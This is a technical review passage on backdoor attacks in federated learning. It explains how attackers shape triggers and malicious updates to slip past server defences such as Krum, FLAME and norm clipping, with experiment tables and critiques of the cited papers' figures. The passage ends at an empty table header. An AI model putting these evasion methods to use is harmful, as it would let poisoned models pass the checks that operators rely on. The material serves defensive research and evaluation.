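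This supports the argument only for one rather crude disguise. With four contradictory outputs, nothing determines which one the model should produce, so the backdoor would probably have been weak for that reason alone. An attacker could instead make the output depend on both the trigger and the question's topic, which would be more complicated but still consistent. A useful test would gradually increase this complexity and record the detection and success rates, to see whether some backdoors still work once the filter begins to miss them.

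## Attackers' experiments that reshape the trigger

Researchers designed the smooth and frequency-injected triggers described earlier mainly to pass checks on images. When the server inspects updates, an attacker has reason to look for a trigger that the model can learn with little change to its weights.

### Why a familiar trigger needs a smaller update

A linear model shows the idea. Suppose the model's score for the attacker's label is the dot product of its weights $w$ and an image's features, and the trigger adds $t$ to those features. The trigger then adds $w \cdot t$ to the score. If the attacker needs it to add at least $m$, and it doesn't yet do so, the shortest sufficient change to the weights has length

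$$\lVert\Delta\rVert = \frac{m - w\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert}$$

If $w = (3, 1, 0)$ and $m = 4$, the trigger (0, 0, 1) uses a feature that has no effect on the label, so the attacker has to raise the third weight from 0 to 4. The trigger (1, 0, 0) uses a feature that already counts strongly towards the label, so the attacker only has to raise the first weight from 3 to 4. The two triggers are the same size, but the second needs an update only a quarter as long.

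*Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (2024) states this principle most clearly. Its attack, DPOT, optimises the trigger so that poisoned data change the model update as little as possible. The mathematical argument covers only linear regression, and deep networks have no such simple formula because their weights also determine the features. Other attacks rely on the same intuition. *FTA* (2023) uses a generative network to make triggers that share hidden features with ordinary data, so that the model processes triggered images the way it already processes images of the target class. *SPA* (2025) argues that a fixed pattern often conflicts with the target class's normal features, but also that a model can link such a distinctive pattern to a label more simply and stably.

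A familiar trigger may be easier to erase. Honest clients keep adjusting the weights that matter for the ordinary task, so in the example they could well push the first weight back down, but nothing in their data would change the third. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that existing triggers tie the backdoor too closely to the main task, which lets honest updates dilute it. They optimise their trigger to separate the two. *SPA* argues the opposite, that aligning the trigger with the target class makes the backdoor last. *Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks* (2026) looks for a trigger and a set of weight changes that together survive averaging.

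A trigger also needs no update if $w \cdot t$ already exceeds $m$, because it then fools even an unpoisoned model. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and the server can't detect it from the updates because the attacker doesn't need to send one. An experiment therefore has to test an optimised trigger on an unpoisoned model to show how much of its success comes from a planted backdoor.

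### Optimised triggers

In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) observed that a trigger optimised on a malicious client's own model often works much less well on the global model after averaging. They therefore looked for a trigger that would work on both the current global model and a hypothetical version of it trained to ignore the trigger.

The A3FL experiments simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and allowed the attack only in the last 100 of 2,000 rounds. With one malicious client and norm clipping, A3FL had a 99.75% success rate on CIFAR-10, while the best of four earlier attacks reached 13.9%. With five malicious clients, A3FL's success rate was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attack ended, while the other attacks' rates had quickly fallen below 50%. Auditors have since reported an error in the A3FL code, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

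Much of this durability did not depend on the imagined model. In a test with 20 malicious clients and ordinary averaging, the success rate after 1,000 further rounds was 84.7% with the full method and 69.0% when the trigger had to fool only the current model. If the trigger partly works on any model, honest training can't erase that effect, because the attacker never planted it. The result would then be weaker evidence against the worry about dilution than it seems. Zhang and colleagues do not report the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model.

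The researchers' experiment with Krum shows that A3FL's updates contributed to its success, but gives little support to the idea that they stood out less than those of fixed-trigger attacks. Krum accepted malicious updates from attacks with fixed triggers more often than from those with optimised triggers, which it accepted only twice. A3FL did better because its success rate quickly reached 100% once Krum had accepted an update. The counts are small, and the attacks differ in more than their triggers, so this doesn't prove that optimised triggers are easier to detect. It suggests that A3FL's advantage lies mainly in how much an accepted update achieves.

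The researchers also call A3FL stealthy because it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.28 percentage points. However, most backdoors preserve clean accuracy, so this is weak evidence that a server would fail to recognise the update. The trigger is a visible patch in the corner of the image.

*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a trigger designed to escape both human and machine inspection. A generative network adds faint noise tailored to each image, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. The malicious client also keeps its model close to the global one and places the backdoor in weights that honest clients seldom change. Nguyen's team reports high success rates on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and says the attack can work with a single malicious client. Because IBA shapes the update as well as the trigger, its success against checks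 on updates can't be credited to the trigger alone.

### Sunglasses and a blue cap

An attacker can also use an ordinary object as the trigger. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tested this with an attack called SABLE. In one task, a network classified hair colour in celebrity photographs, and sunglasses made it label the hair black. In the other, a small blue cap above a stop sign made the network classify the sign as a different one. Unlike in A3FL and IBA, the attacker could not fine-tune the trigger pixel by pixel, because the sunglasses or cap had to remain plausible.

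SABLE trains the malicious model to classify clean images correctly, give triggered images the attacker's label, and form clearly different internal representations of the same image with and without the trigger. A penalty keeps the malicious model's weights close to the global model's, and the attack also limits changes to the weights that matter most for clean images.

Herath and colleagues simulated eight clients, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round. They compared SABLE with plain backdoor training on a mixture of clean and triggered images. The table lists the success rate of plain training first and that of SABLE second. ResNet-18 is a network with shortcuts between its layers, while VGG-16 is a simple stack of layers. Trimmed mean discards the extreme values proposed for each weight before averaging, and FilterFL tries to identify and exclude the backdoor part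 of what the model has newly learned.

| Defence | Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Hair colour, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2%, 81.3% | 91.6%, 91.7% | 96.6%, 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0%, 86.5% | 84.7%, 83.6% | 97.8%, 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1%, 84.5% | 79.1%, 94.5% | 63.4%, 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3%, 59.8% | 70.3%, 80.2% | 98.8%, 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1%, 87.8% | 57.6%, 78.1% | 89.8%, 90.0% |

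SABLE's clearest advantage is against Multi-Krum, which evidently rejected many of the plain attack's updates but not SABLE's. With SABLE's updates accepted, clean accuracy on the hair-colour task with ResNet-18 fell to 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the honest clients took part. An operator with a clean test set might notice a drop that large.

Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with artificial patches substantially underestimate the threat from natural triggers. Their experiments don't test this, because both attacks in the table use the same sunglasses and caps, and neither uses a patch. The table compares two ways of training the malicious model. The researchers also write that natural triggers alone are not enough to get past defences reliably. In the FreqFed experiments, a trigger based on a natural feature of the image was no harder to stop than a pixel pattern.

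Even the plain attack succeeded 98.8% of the time against FLAME on traffic signs, which is surprising because FLAME's developers had reported 0% in their own tests. The small number of clients may partly explain this. FLAME needs a cluster of just over half the clients, which here means five, and the six honest clients had deliberately dissimilar data. In a separate test with ten clients, SABLE's success rate reached 100% under ordinary averaging, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum once four clients were malicious.

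The backdoor may respond partly to traces of the AI image editor that added the sunglasses and caps to both the training and the test images. Zeng and colleagues had found that generative networks can leave high-frequency marks in pictures. Testing with photographs of people wearing real sunglasses would settle this, but Herath and colleagues leave physical triggers to future work. They also do not report how often an unpoisoned model classifies the edited faces as "black hair", so the 59.8% success rate against FLAME is hard to interpret.

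### Fractal pieces

In the distributed backdoor attack, each piece of the split trigger is a weaker signal than the whole, so attackers may need more poisoned images. *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, published in November 2025, replaces the ordinary pattern with a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole, so that each piece should remain nearly as recognisable as the complete trigger. The attack, called FTDBA, uses the Koch curve, a jagged line like the edge of a snowflake.

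In a CIFAR-10 simulation with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, FTDBA had a success rate of 92.3% with 1,120 poisoned images, while the ordinary split trigger reached 78.5% with 1,795. The paper's figures are inconsistent, so they warrant some caution. Elsewhere it gives 1,250 images for the 92.3% rate, and it lists a fractal piece as $16^{0.22} = 2.3$ times as strong as an ordinary one, although $16^{0.22}$ is about 1.84.

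The fractal's regularity makes it easier to detect. With an unvaried fractal, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, but the detection rate was 41.2%, compared with 35.1% for the ordinary split trigger. The researchers therefore varied the angles within the fractal during training. This lowered the detection rate to 12.3% and the success rate to 92.3%.

The detector used for these figures was weak. It missed about 65% of the ordinary split triggers, whereas the frequency classifier of Zeng and colleagues caught nearly all triggered images in their own tests. The fall from 35.1% to 12.3% is therefore weak evidence of how FTDBA would fare against a good detector. The FTDBA researchers estimate that a defence designed to find fractal structure might detect it with 40% to 50% accuracy.

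They also tested four other detectors:

| Detector | What it inspects | Split trigger detected | FTDBA detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral anomaly detection | Images or their internal representations | 35.1% | 12.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | The trained model, using some clean images | 41.7% | 14.9% |
| ABS | The trained model, using some clean images | 38.4% | 13.5% |
| FL-Defender | Clients' updates | 33.9% | 10.2% |
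| FoolsGold | Clients' updates | 29.5% | 8.7% |

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger that would make the model give a particular label, while ABS stimulates individual neurons and checks whether any of them forces the model's output to one label. A server with some clean images could run either method on the global model. FL-Defender compares the angles between clients' last-layer gradients.

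The paper does not specify the spectral detector precisely. It discusses image frequencies, but for frequency-based detection it cites Spectral Signatures (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018), which looks for outliers among the model's internal representations of training images. "Spectral" there refers to the singular values of a matrix, not image frequencies. Both this method and a detector based on image frequencies need images that the server doesn't have.

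None of the five transforms clients' updates into frequencies, so the experiments don't show whether FTDBA would evade FreqFed or a similar defence.

The detection percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain what counts as a detection for each defense. FoolsGold and FL-Defender reduce the influence of suspicious clients rather than simply flagging them, while Neural Cleanse and ABS evaluate a whole model. The results are averages over ten runs, and one verdict per run would give only multiples of 10%, so the percentages must be based on something else. The paper also gives no false-alarm rates. If a detector wrongly flagged 12% of clean cases, detecting 12.3% of attacks would be hardly better than chance.

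### What a random phase does to a spectrum

*Unveiling Hidden Threats* also offers a proof that varying the angles hides the fractal's frequencies. It describes each frequency $k$ of the trigger by a complex number $c_k$, whose magnitude is the strength of the wave and whose phase is its position. A random change of angle $\Delta\theta$ turns this number into $c_k e^{ik\Delta\theta}$. A factor of the form $e^{i\varphi}$ always has magnitude 1, so the power at that frequency, which is the squared magnitude, doesn't change:

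$$\left|c_k e^{ik\Delta\theta}\right|^2 = |c_k|^2$$

The proof nevertheless concludes that the average power falls to $|c_k|^2 e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the angles. This is the correct formula for a different quantity, the squared magnitude of the average complex number:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\!\left[c_k e^{ik\Delta\theta}\right]\right|^2 = |c_k|^2 e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$$

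Suppose two triggered images have coefficients of 3 and −3 at some frequency. The average coefficient is 0, but each image has a power of 9 at that frequency, so the average power is also 9. When $k\sigma = 1$, the proof implies that about 37% of the power remains, but all of it does. A detector would measure no reduction, whether it used the power in each image or averaged those powers over many images.

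Even if the theorem were right, it would not match how the attack works. Under the theorem, the trigger becomes better hidden as the angles vary more. But FTDBA varies them less as training goes on, and the paper describes the small variations at the end as the stage in which the trigger blends into normal data.

Varying the angles might still hide the trigger in another way, by spreading its power over more frequencies across a set of images, because rotating a line in a picture also rotates the waves that make it up. That could explain the measured drop in detection, but the proof covers only changes of phase. The cause of the drop is harder to tell because the 41.2% detection rate is listed in the ablation table for a fractal with no variation, but described in the text as the result of removing only the first stage of variation.

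### Network architecture and added noise

Two of the FTDBA researchers continued this work in March 2026. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* whether a fractal trigger works better in some network architectures than in others. Their attack, TFI, spreads a fractal over many image frequencies and favours clients whose models respond strongly to it. The paper's figures warrant caution because its conclusion describes a different attack, FDBA, which uses edges and noise and has a 94.5% success rate on CIFAR-10.

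For each network $f$, the researchers calculate a compatibility coefficient that compares its response to a fractal trigger with its response to an ordinary one:

$$\text{SCC}(f) = \frac{\text{response of } f \text{ to the fractal trigger}}{\text{response of } f \text{ to the ordinary trigger}}$$

They estimate each response by how much the trigger increases the size of the model's gradient. If a fractal increases it by 3 units and an ordinary patch by 2, the coefficient is 1.5. Networks with shortcuts or many connections between layers had higher coefficients and were easier to backdoor. To reach an 85% success rate on CIFAR-10, the attack needed to poison 5% of the data on two such networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and about 12% on ViT-Base, which processes images with self-attention.

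Across the networks tested on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the coefficient and the success rate was 0.91. This estimate is imprecise because there were only a handful of networks. With five, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.99. The coefficient is also higher for triggers that produce larger gradients, which conflicts with the idea that a stealthy trigger should need only a small change to the weights.

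One of TFI's experiments tests that idea more directly by replacing the fractal with an ordinary trigger and leaving the rest of the attack as it was:

| Version of TFI | Success rate | Detection rate | Cosine similarity to honest updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 89.2% | 18.5% | 0.87 |
| Ordinary trigger | 72.5% | 62.3% | 0.68 |
| No selection of responsive clients | 68.3% | 35.7% | 0.79 |

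The first two rows are better evidence that a trigger's shape affects the update than comparisons between entirely different attacks. But Wang and colleagues do not report how similar honest clients' updates were to each other. If the honest updates had a typical similarity of 0.95, an update at 0.87 could still stand out. They again report detection rates without false-alarm rates. They tested Krum, added noise and Spectral Signatures. They describe Spectral Signatures as a frequency-domain method, but they too did not test a defence that transforms updates.

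The third row shows that TFI depends heavily on controlling the right clients. To find them, the attacker would have to measure how strongly the models of many clients respond to the trigger, then take control of the most responsive ones. According to the paper, the server sends the images for this measurement. That gives the attacker more power than most studies assume.

Wang and colleagues found that TFI was less effective on ResNet-18 when they added the kind of random noise used in differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one client can influence the model. The attack's success rate fell from 89.2% without a defence to 70.1%, 58.7% and 37.8% at noise levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. They do not give the clean accuracy at these levels, so it is unclear whether a model with enough noise to stop the attack would still be accurate enough to use.

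## Attackers' experiments that reshape the update

A malicious client controls how it trains and what it sends, so it can shape its update to look normal by whatever statistic the server computes. Most of the experiments that showed this are from 2018 to 2023. Their exact success rates are out of date because defences have changed, but the geometry behind them still applies to any server that screens updates by length, angle or distance.

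### A small component at right angles

Suppose a malicious client works out the update $h$ that it would have sent honestly, and adds a backdoor component $b$ that is a quarter as long and at right angles to it. The total is only 3% longer than $h$, and

$$\cos(h+b,\,h)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1/4)^2}}\approx 0.97$$

An honest client with nearly the same data would send an update close to $h$, so the malicious update would have a similarity of about 0.97 to that client's. The honest cat and dog clients in the earlier three-weight example had a similarity of only 0.6. If $b$ is also at right angles to the dog client's update, adding $b$ to the cat client's update lowers its similarity to the dog client's from 0.6 to 0.58. The server would have to detect that small drop even though honest clients differ from each other by far more.

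Honest updates can be even less alike than this. In a word-prediction task on Reddit posts, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found them almost at right angles, with a variance in cosine similarity of $3.6\times10^{-7}$. One attacker's backdoor component can hardly lower similarities that are already near zero. Colluders who all add the same component are easier to detect, because any two of them would have a similarity of about 0.06, roughly a hundred times the standard deviation among honest clients. They can avoid this by each sending a different part of the backdoor, with the parts at right angles to each other.

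However, a small component also moves the model only slightly toward the backdoor. If the server averages ten equally weighted updates, a lone attacker's component shrinks to a tenth of its size. The last column below gives the number of rounds that attacker would need to move the model in the backdoor direction by the length of one honest update, assuming that honest training erases none of this movement between rounds.

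| Length of backdoor component (honest update = 1) | Cosine with honest version | Total length | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10.05 | 1 |

Two attackers whose updates move the model in the same direction would need half as many rounds as one. An attacker who wants to avoid notice therefore needs more rounds, more clients or a backdoor that works with a smaller change to the model.

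### Penalising deviation during training

Bagdasaryan's team introduced constrain-and-scale in 2018. The malicious client trains with an added penalty for anything the server would flag as abnormal, then multiplies the resulting change so that it survives averaging. Many different sets of weights can contain the same backdoor, and the penalty steers training towards one that the server would score as ordinary. To design the penalty, the attacker has to know what the server measures. Fereidooni's team used the same kind of penalty when they tested FreqFed against an attacker who imitated honest clients' low frequencies.

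The best-known experiment used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. A single malicious client in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task, and the backdoor then faded gradually. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data. The server only averaged the updates, so the results show how effective scaling the malicious update is but provide little evidence about concealment.

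The researchers tested concealment on the Reddit task, with a detector that compares each submitted model's direction with that of the previous global model. Constrain-and-scale produced more accurate backdoors than scaling alone while keeping the cosine similarity high. They plotted the trade-off between backdoor accuracy and similarity but didn't choose a detection threshold, so they gave no detection rate to compare with later work. FLAME and FreqFed each reduced the attack's success rate to 0% in later tests by their own developers.

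Concealment also restricts which backdoors an attacker can plant. When the researchers trained models to complete a sentence about pasta from Astoria and scaled the updates by 80, the ending "tastes delicious" needed an update of length 26.7, while "is palatable" needed 89.5. Backdoors needed shorter updates when the word before the ending was rare and the ending was common. In a separate test, the server clipped updates to a length of 15 and added noise. Five of ten sentences needed updates longer than 15. Some of the others still worked, but only when attackers made up at least 5% of the 1,000 clients in the round.

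### Staying within a distance limit

An attacker can also set a hard limit on how far its model may move from the global model. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the malicious client trains as usual, but whenever its weights exceed the limit, it moves them back to the nearest point within it. If the limit is no larger than the server's threshold for update length, every malicious update passes the length check.

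*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested a backdoor that made a CIFAR-10 model classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. There were 200 clients, with ten in each round and one attacker in every tenth round. CIFAR-10 has no pictures of these planes, so honest clients had little data that would correct the mistake. An attacker who only poisoned data got past norm clipping and a median-based rule, but Krum and Multi-Krum usually rejected its updates for being too far from the others. An attacker who also kept the update within a carefully tuned distance of the global model got past all of these defences, and the backdoor survived a small amount of added noise. Both attackers used the same pictures, so the distance limit explains the difference. Krum strengthened the attack, because each time it chose the malicious update it discarded every honest one.

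The server can't simply be stricter, because in the same experiment a distance filter strict enough to stop the careless attacker also shut out honest clients with unusual pictures. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients some Southwest pictures with the correct label, and Krum never selected those clients either. Multi-Krum selected them only when several took part in the same round.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) slows the attack. The attacker needed longer to plant the backdoor when it took part less often, though even rare participation eventually worked. The attack also weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of the planes used in the backdoor.

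Controlling an update's length may not be enough to evade a server that checks its direction. AlignIns nearly always stopped PGD in its developers' 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, but only with well-chosen thresholds.

### Hiding within honest variation

The attackers in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) make small, coordinated changes to many weights, each well within the range of honest values. The paper challenged the assumption that an attacker has to change some weights by a large amount.

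A simplified calculation shows why this defeats a distance check. Suppose a model has $d$ weights, and honest clients' values for each one vary independently around a mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest clients then differ by about $2d\sigma^2$ in squared distance, because both deviate from the mean. If a malicious client shifts every weight by $z\sigma$ from the mean, its squared distance from an honest client is about

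$$(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$$

With $z = 0.2$ this is $1.04\,d\sigma^2$, about half the squared distance between two honest clients. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, so it would choose the malicious one. A trimmed mean would also keep the malicious update's values, because none of them is extreme.

The shift can still be powerful because it is coordinated. In a model with a million weights, shifting each by $0.2\sigma$ moves the update $200\sigma$ in one direction, while an honest client typically deviates by only about $\sigma$ in that direction. A server that knew the direction could spot the attack at once, but the attack doesn't stand out in the total distance over all weights.

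How far attackers can shift their value and still have it chosen as the median depends on how many of them there are. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, two honest clients must lie beyond that value. Baruch and colleagues calculate a maximum shift of 1.75 standard deviations, but they treat the two clients as a share of all 50. Only the 26 honest clients can lie beyond the attackers' value, so the limit is about 1.43. This doesn't affect their main backdoor experiments, which used a shift of at most 0.2 standard deviations.

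In those experiments, 12 of 51 clients were malicious, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of the image. Bulyan, the newest defence tested, applies Krum repeatedly to select a group of clients, then takes a trimmed mean of their updates.

| Server's rule | Success on MNIST | Success on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
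| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model was 59.6% accurate. Plain averaging resisted the attack best because the 39 honest clients diluted the small shifts, whereas the defences threw out honest values and kept malicious ones. A server can't rely on this dilution, though, because with a larger shift on MNIST, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging.

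The attack depends on several assumptions. Baruch's team divided the data at random, so all clients had similar data and the attackers could estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates from their own clean training. They also assumed that honest values for each weight follow a bell curve. With non-IID data, honest values would vary more, which would let an attacker alter an update further without standing out but make the spread harder to estimate. The attackers also made up almost a quarter of the clients and took part in every round, which would be hard to arrange in a network of millions of phones.

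### Weights that honest clients rarely change

Most of the length of an honest update comes from a small share of the weights. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) therefore keeps the backdoor out of the weights that changed most in the previous round, so honest clients are less likely to overwrite it. The backdoor component is also nearly at right angles to honest updates, as in the 0.97 example, so it has little effect on a similarity score dominated by the largest changes.

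Neurotoxin is designed to make backdoors last, and its experiments focus much less on whether it hides them. In the main task, 8,000 simulated phones trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts, with ten phones in each round and norm clipping always on. With a three-word trigger, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 78 rounds after the attacker left when the attack was ordinary, and for 123 rounds with Neurotoxin. With a trigger of one common word, which honest clients overwrite more easily, the backdoor lasted 32 rounds with the ordinary attack and 122 with Neurotoxin.

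Neurotoxin was more sensitive to noise than the ordinary attack. When the server added a small amount of noise to the model, the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary backdoor's fell from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that honest training already disturbs the weights an ordinary backdoor uses, so extra noise makes less difference there.

In one test, a network trained to recognise normal updates failed to flag the malicious ones. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's use of realistic data, not to the choice of weights.

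Recent results are less favourable to the attacker. In 2025, Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's benefit depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. With different data, each client avoids different weights, and together they spread the backdoor into weights that honest clients also use. AlignIns also stopped Neurotoxin in its developers' tests, but the attack may have been poorly tuned. The developers' version of Neurotoxin avoided a quarter of the weights, while the original Neurotoxin paper found that the method helps only when the avoided share is small and used 1% in one of its analyses.

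### A few critical layers

A backdoor may depend on only a few of a network's layers. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues showed this in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) by swapping layers between a clean and a backdoored copy of a five-layer network. Moving one particular layer from the backdoored copy into the clean one installed the backdoor, and replacing that layer in the backdoored copy with its clean version removed it.

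Changing only such layers makes the distance between whole models less useful for detection. If 20 layers contribute equally to an update's squared distance from other updates, doubling one layer's contribution raises the total by 5%. The attackers in this experiment more than offset this increase by replacing their other layers with an average of the same layers from their clean models. They also simulated the server's filter and poisoned fewer layers if it rejected their updates.

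In *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) tested a refined version that retrains the poisoned layers to fit better with the clean ones. Both teams simulated 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, with ten participating in each round. The table shows their results against FLAME on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and ResNet-18.

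| Attack and team | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, both teams | 5.6% | 74.9% | 7.2% |
| Critical layers, Zhuang and colleagues | 93.0% | 59.4% | 90.2% |
| Critical layers, Foroughi and colleagues | 57.0% | 63.9% | 82.1% |
| Refined version, Foroughi and colleagues | 89.5% | 58.6% | 97.0% |

In two of these tests, FLAME accepted malicious updates more often than honest ones. The averaged layers place a malicious model near the centre of the group, while models from honest clients with unusual data are further out.

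The 2026 results confirm that attacks on a few layers can still get past FLAME, but they are weak evidence that the refinement helps. On a small network trained on clothing images, the refined attack succeeded against FLAME 66.3% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the original. Foroughi and colleagues also found a much lower acceptance rate for the original attack than its inventors did. Their BadNets figures match the earlier paper's to two decimal places, so Foroughi and colleagues probably copied the figures instead of repeating the experiment. They describe their results as coming from the best run, whereas the matching BadNets success rates are averages over five runs.

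An accepted update doesn't always produce a working backdoor. When Zhuang and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen non-critical layers, FLAME accepted 98.5% of the malicious updates on similar data, but the backdoor succeeded only 46.5% of the time on ResNet-18 and 3.4% on VGG-19, a deeper network without shortcuts. Poisoning the same number of critical layers gave success rates of 89.9% and 83.9%, respectively.

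The attacker also has to limit how much it changes those layers. On the clothing images, FLAME began to catch the attack when the malicious layers moved more than 60% of the way from the clean average to their fully backdoored values, and Multi-Krum did so above 70%. Zhuang's team acknowledges that the method may not support the heavy scaling needed to plant a backdoor in one round. They also report a success rate of at least 52% against defences that check each layer separately.

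The critical-layers attack also lowered clean accuracy somewhat. With FLAME defending a ResNet-18 model, clean accuracy was 71.5% under this attack and 76.0% under BadNets, which FLAME mostly blocked.

### Adjusting from feedback

The attacks described so far work best when the attacker can predict the server's filter. In *3DFed* (2023), Li, Ye and colleagues argue that earlier attacks require too much information about the system and usually aim to evade only one kind of check. In their method, the attacker learns from the server's responses instead.

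An attacker can work out which updates the server accepts because the server sends its new model back to the clients, and the attacker can check it for signs that its last update was included. Suppose a server rejects updates longer than 5. If an attacker's update of length 8 fails and one of length 4 gets through, it can soon find the threshold by trying lengths in between. Bagdasaryan's team had described a cruder version in which the attacker sends longer and longer updates from one client until the server bans it. Either way, the attacker loses rounds or clients, since a rejected update adds nothing to the backdoor.

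Feedback helps an attacker only if some available setting gets a working backdoor past the filter. Against FreqFed, for example, 3DFed did hardly better than no attack. Earlier reports of 3DFed's success against DeepSight are less reliable because Dao's team found an error in the 3DFed code that weakened DeepSight.

Zhuang's team reports that poisoning critical layers beat 3DFed's constrained training by 82 percentage points against Multi-Krum. The comparison appears to cover only that part of 3DFed, so it doesn't show how much 3DFed's feedback contributes.

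### One large update or many small ones

Dao and colleagues' 2025 experiments show how much the choice between speed and concealment matters. In one version, malicious clients scaled up their updates in a single round. In the other, they sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them during 300 rounds. Both versions used the same fixed pixel pattern on CIFAR-10, and neither added a penalty or distance limit to disguise the updates. The table gives success rates averaged over 30 rounds.

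| Server's rule | One round, scaled | Many rounds, unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 86.5% |

Norm clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the scaled attack but not the slow one, even though the slow attackers made no effort to hide. Krum stopped the slow attack but not the scaled one. Dao's team explains that Krum selects updates with close neighbours, and the scaled updates were close to each other, though far from the honest ones.

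One other rule, robust learning rate, did fairly well against both attacks. It reverses the change to any weight if too few clients agree on the direction of that change. It held the scaled attack to 0.0% and the slow one to an average of 11.3%, although the slow attack still reached 100% in at least one round.

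## Worst-case evidence from proofs and fully informed attackers

An attack may fail in an experiment because the defence works, or because the researchers tuned the attack badly or gave the attacker too little information. They can reduce this doubt by simulating an attacker who knows everything, or by proving what any attacker or detector can do. These are worst cases, so a defence that fails in them may still stop an ordinary attacker.

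### Measuring an attack by its deviation

Fenaux and colleagues set out a general theory of federated backdoors in *Hammer and Anvil*, which they published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They describe each attack by one number, the deviation $\delta$, which is the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{\text{honest } i} \Delta_i\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{malicious } i} \Delta_i\Big] \right\rVert$$

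Here $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness in data and training. In the earlier three-weight example, the honest cat and dog clients send (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), which average to (2, 2, 0). A malicious client that sends (2, 2, 1) has a deviation of 1. Multiplying its update by ten raises the deviation to about 27.

Outlier filters such as Krum and limits on each client's influence such as norm clipping should work best against large deviations. A filter can easily spot a malicious update far from the honest majority, and a limit on influence removes most of the update's extra length.

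Fine-tuning should work best against small deviations. After combining the updates, the server trains the model a little more on its own clean data, which pulls the weights towards those of a model without a backdoor. This soon removes a small malicious change, but removing a large one takes so much extra training that the model may lose what it learned from the clients.

An attacker can exploit the gap between these defences. Suppose a filter stops every backdoor with a deviation above 5, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor below 3. A backdoor with a deviation of 4 gets past both. If better fine-tuning removed every backdoor below 6, the gap would close. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap in this way.

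They call their other statements propositions and corollaries, but support them with short informal arguments instead of proofs. One corollary is that every filter or influence limit has a threshold above which it removes the backdoor. Norm clipping is a counterexample. It shortens updates that exceed the limit without changing their direction, so if an update at the limit plants the backdoor, every longer update in that direction does too. In the team's own experiment, an update at the limit did plant the backdoor.

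Another corollary is that a small enough deviation gets past any filter that accepts at least one update. The researchers infer that an attacker can beat any filter used alone. But an accepted update may be too weak to plant a backdoor, as Zhuang and colleagues found when they poisoned non-critical layers.

The deviation also doesn't account for how much honest clients differ from each other. In the example, the malicious update is 1 away from the honest average, while both honest updates are 1.4 away. A filter based on distance from that average could not reject the malicious client without also rejecting the honest ones. If the honest updates were within 0.1 of each other, the same deviation would stand out. The theory gives a good reason to combine a filter with fine-tuning, but an operator can't use it to determine which deviations are safe.

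### An attacker who sees every honest update

Fenaux and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who knows the server's rule and all its settings, and reads every honest update in a round before sending its own. They simulated 20 clients training a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and looked for the smallest number of malicious clients that could break each defence. They appear to count a defence as broken when the attack succeeds more than half the time. They averaged the results over three runs.

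| Defence | Malicious clients needed | Success rate with that number | Clean accuracy with that number | Success rate with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
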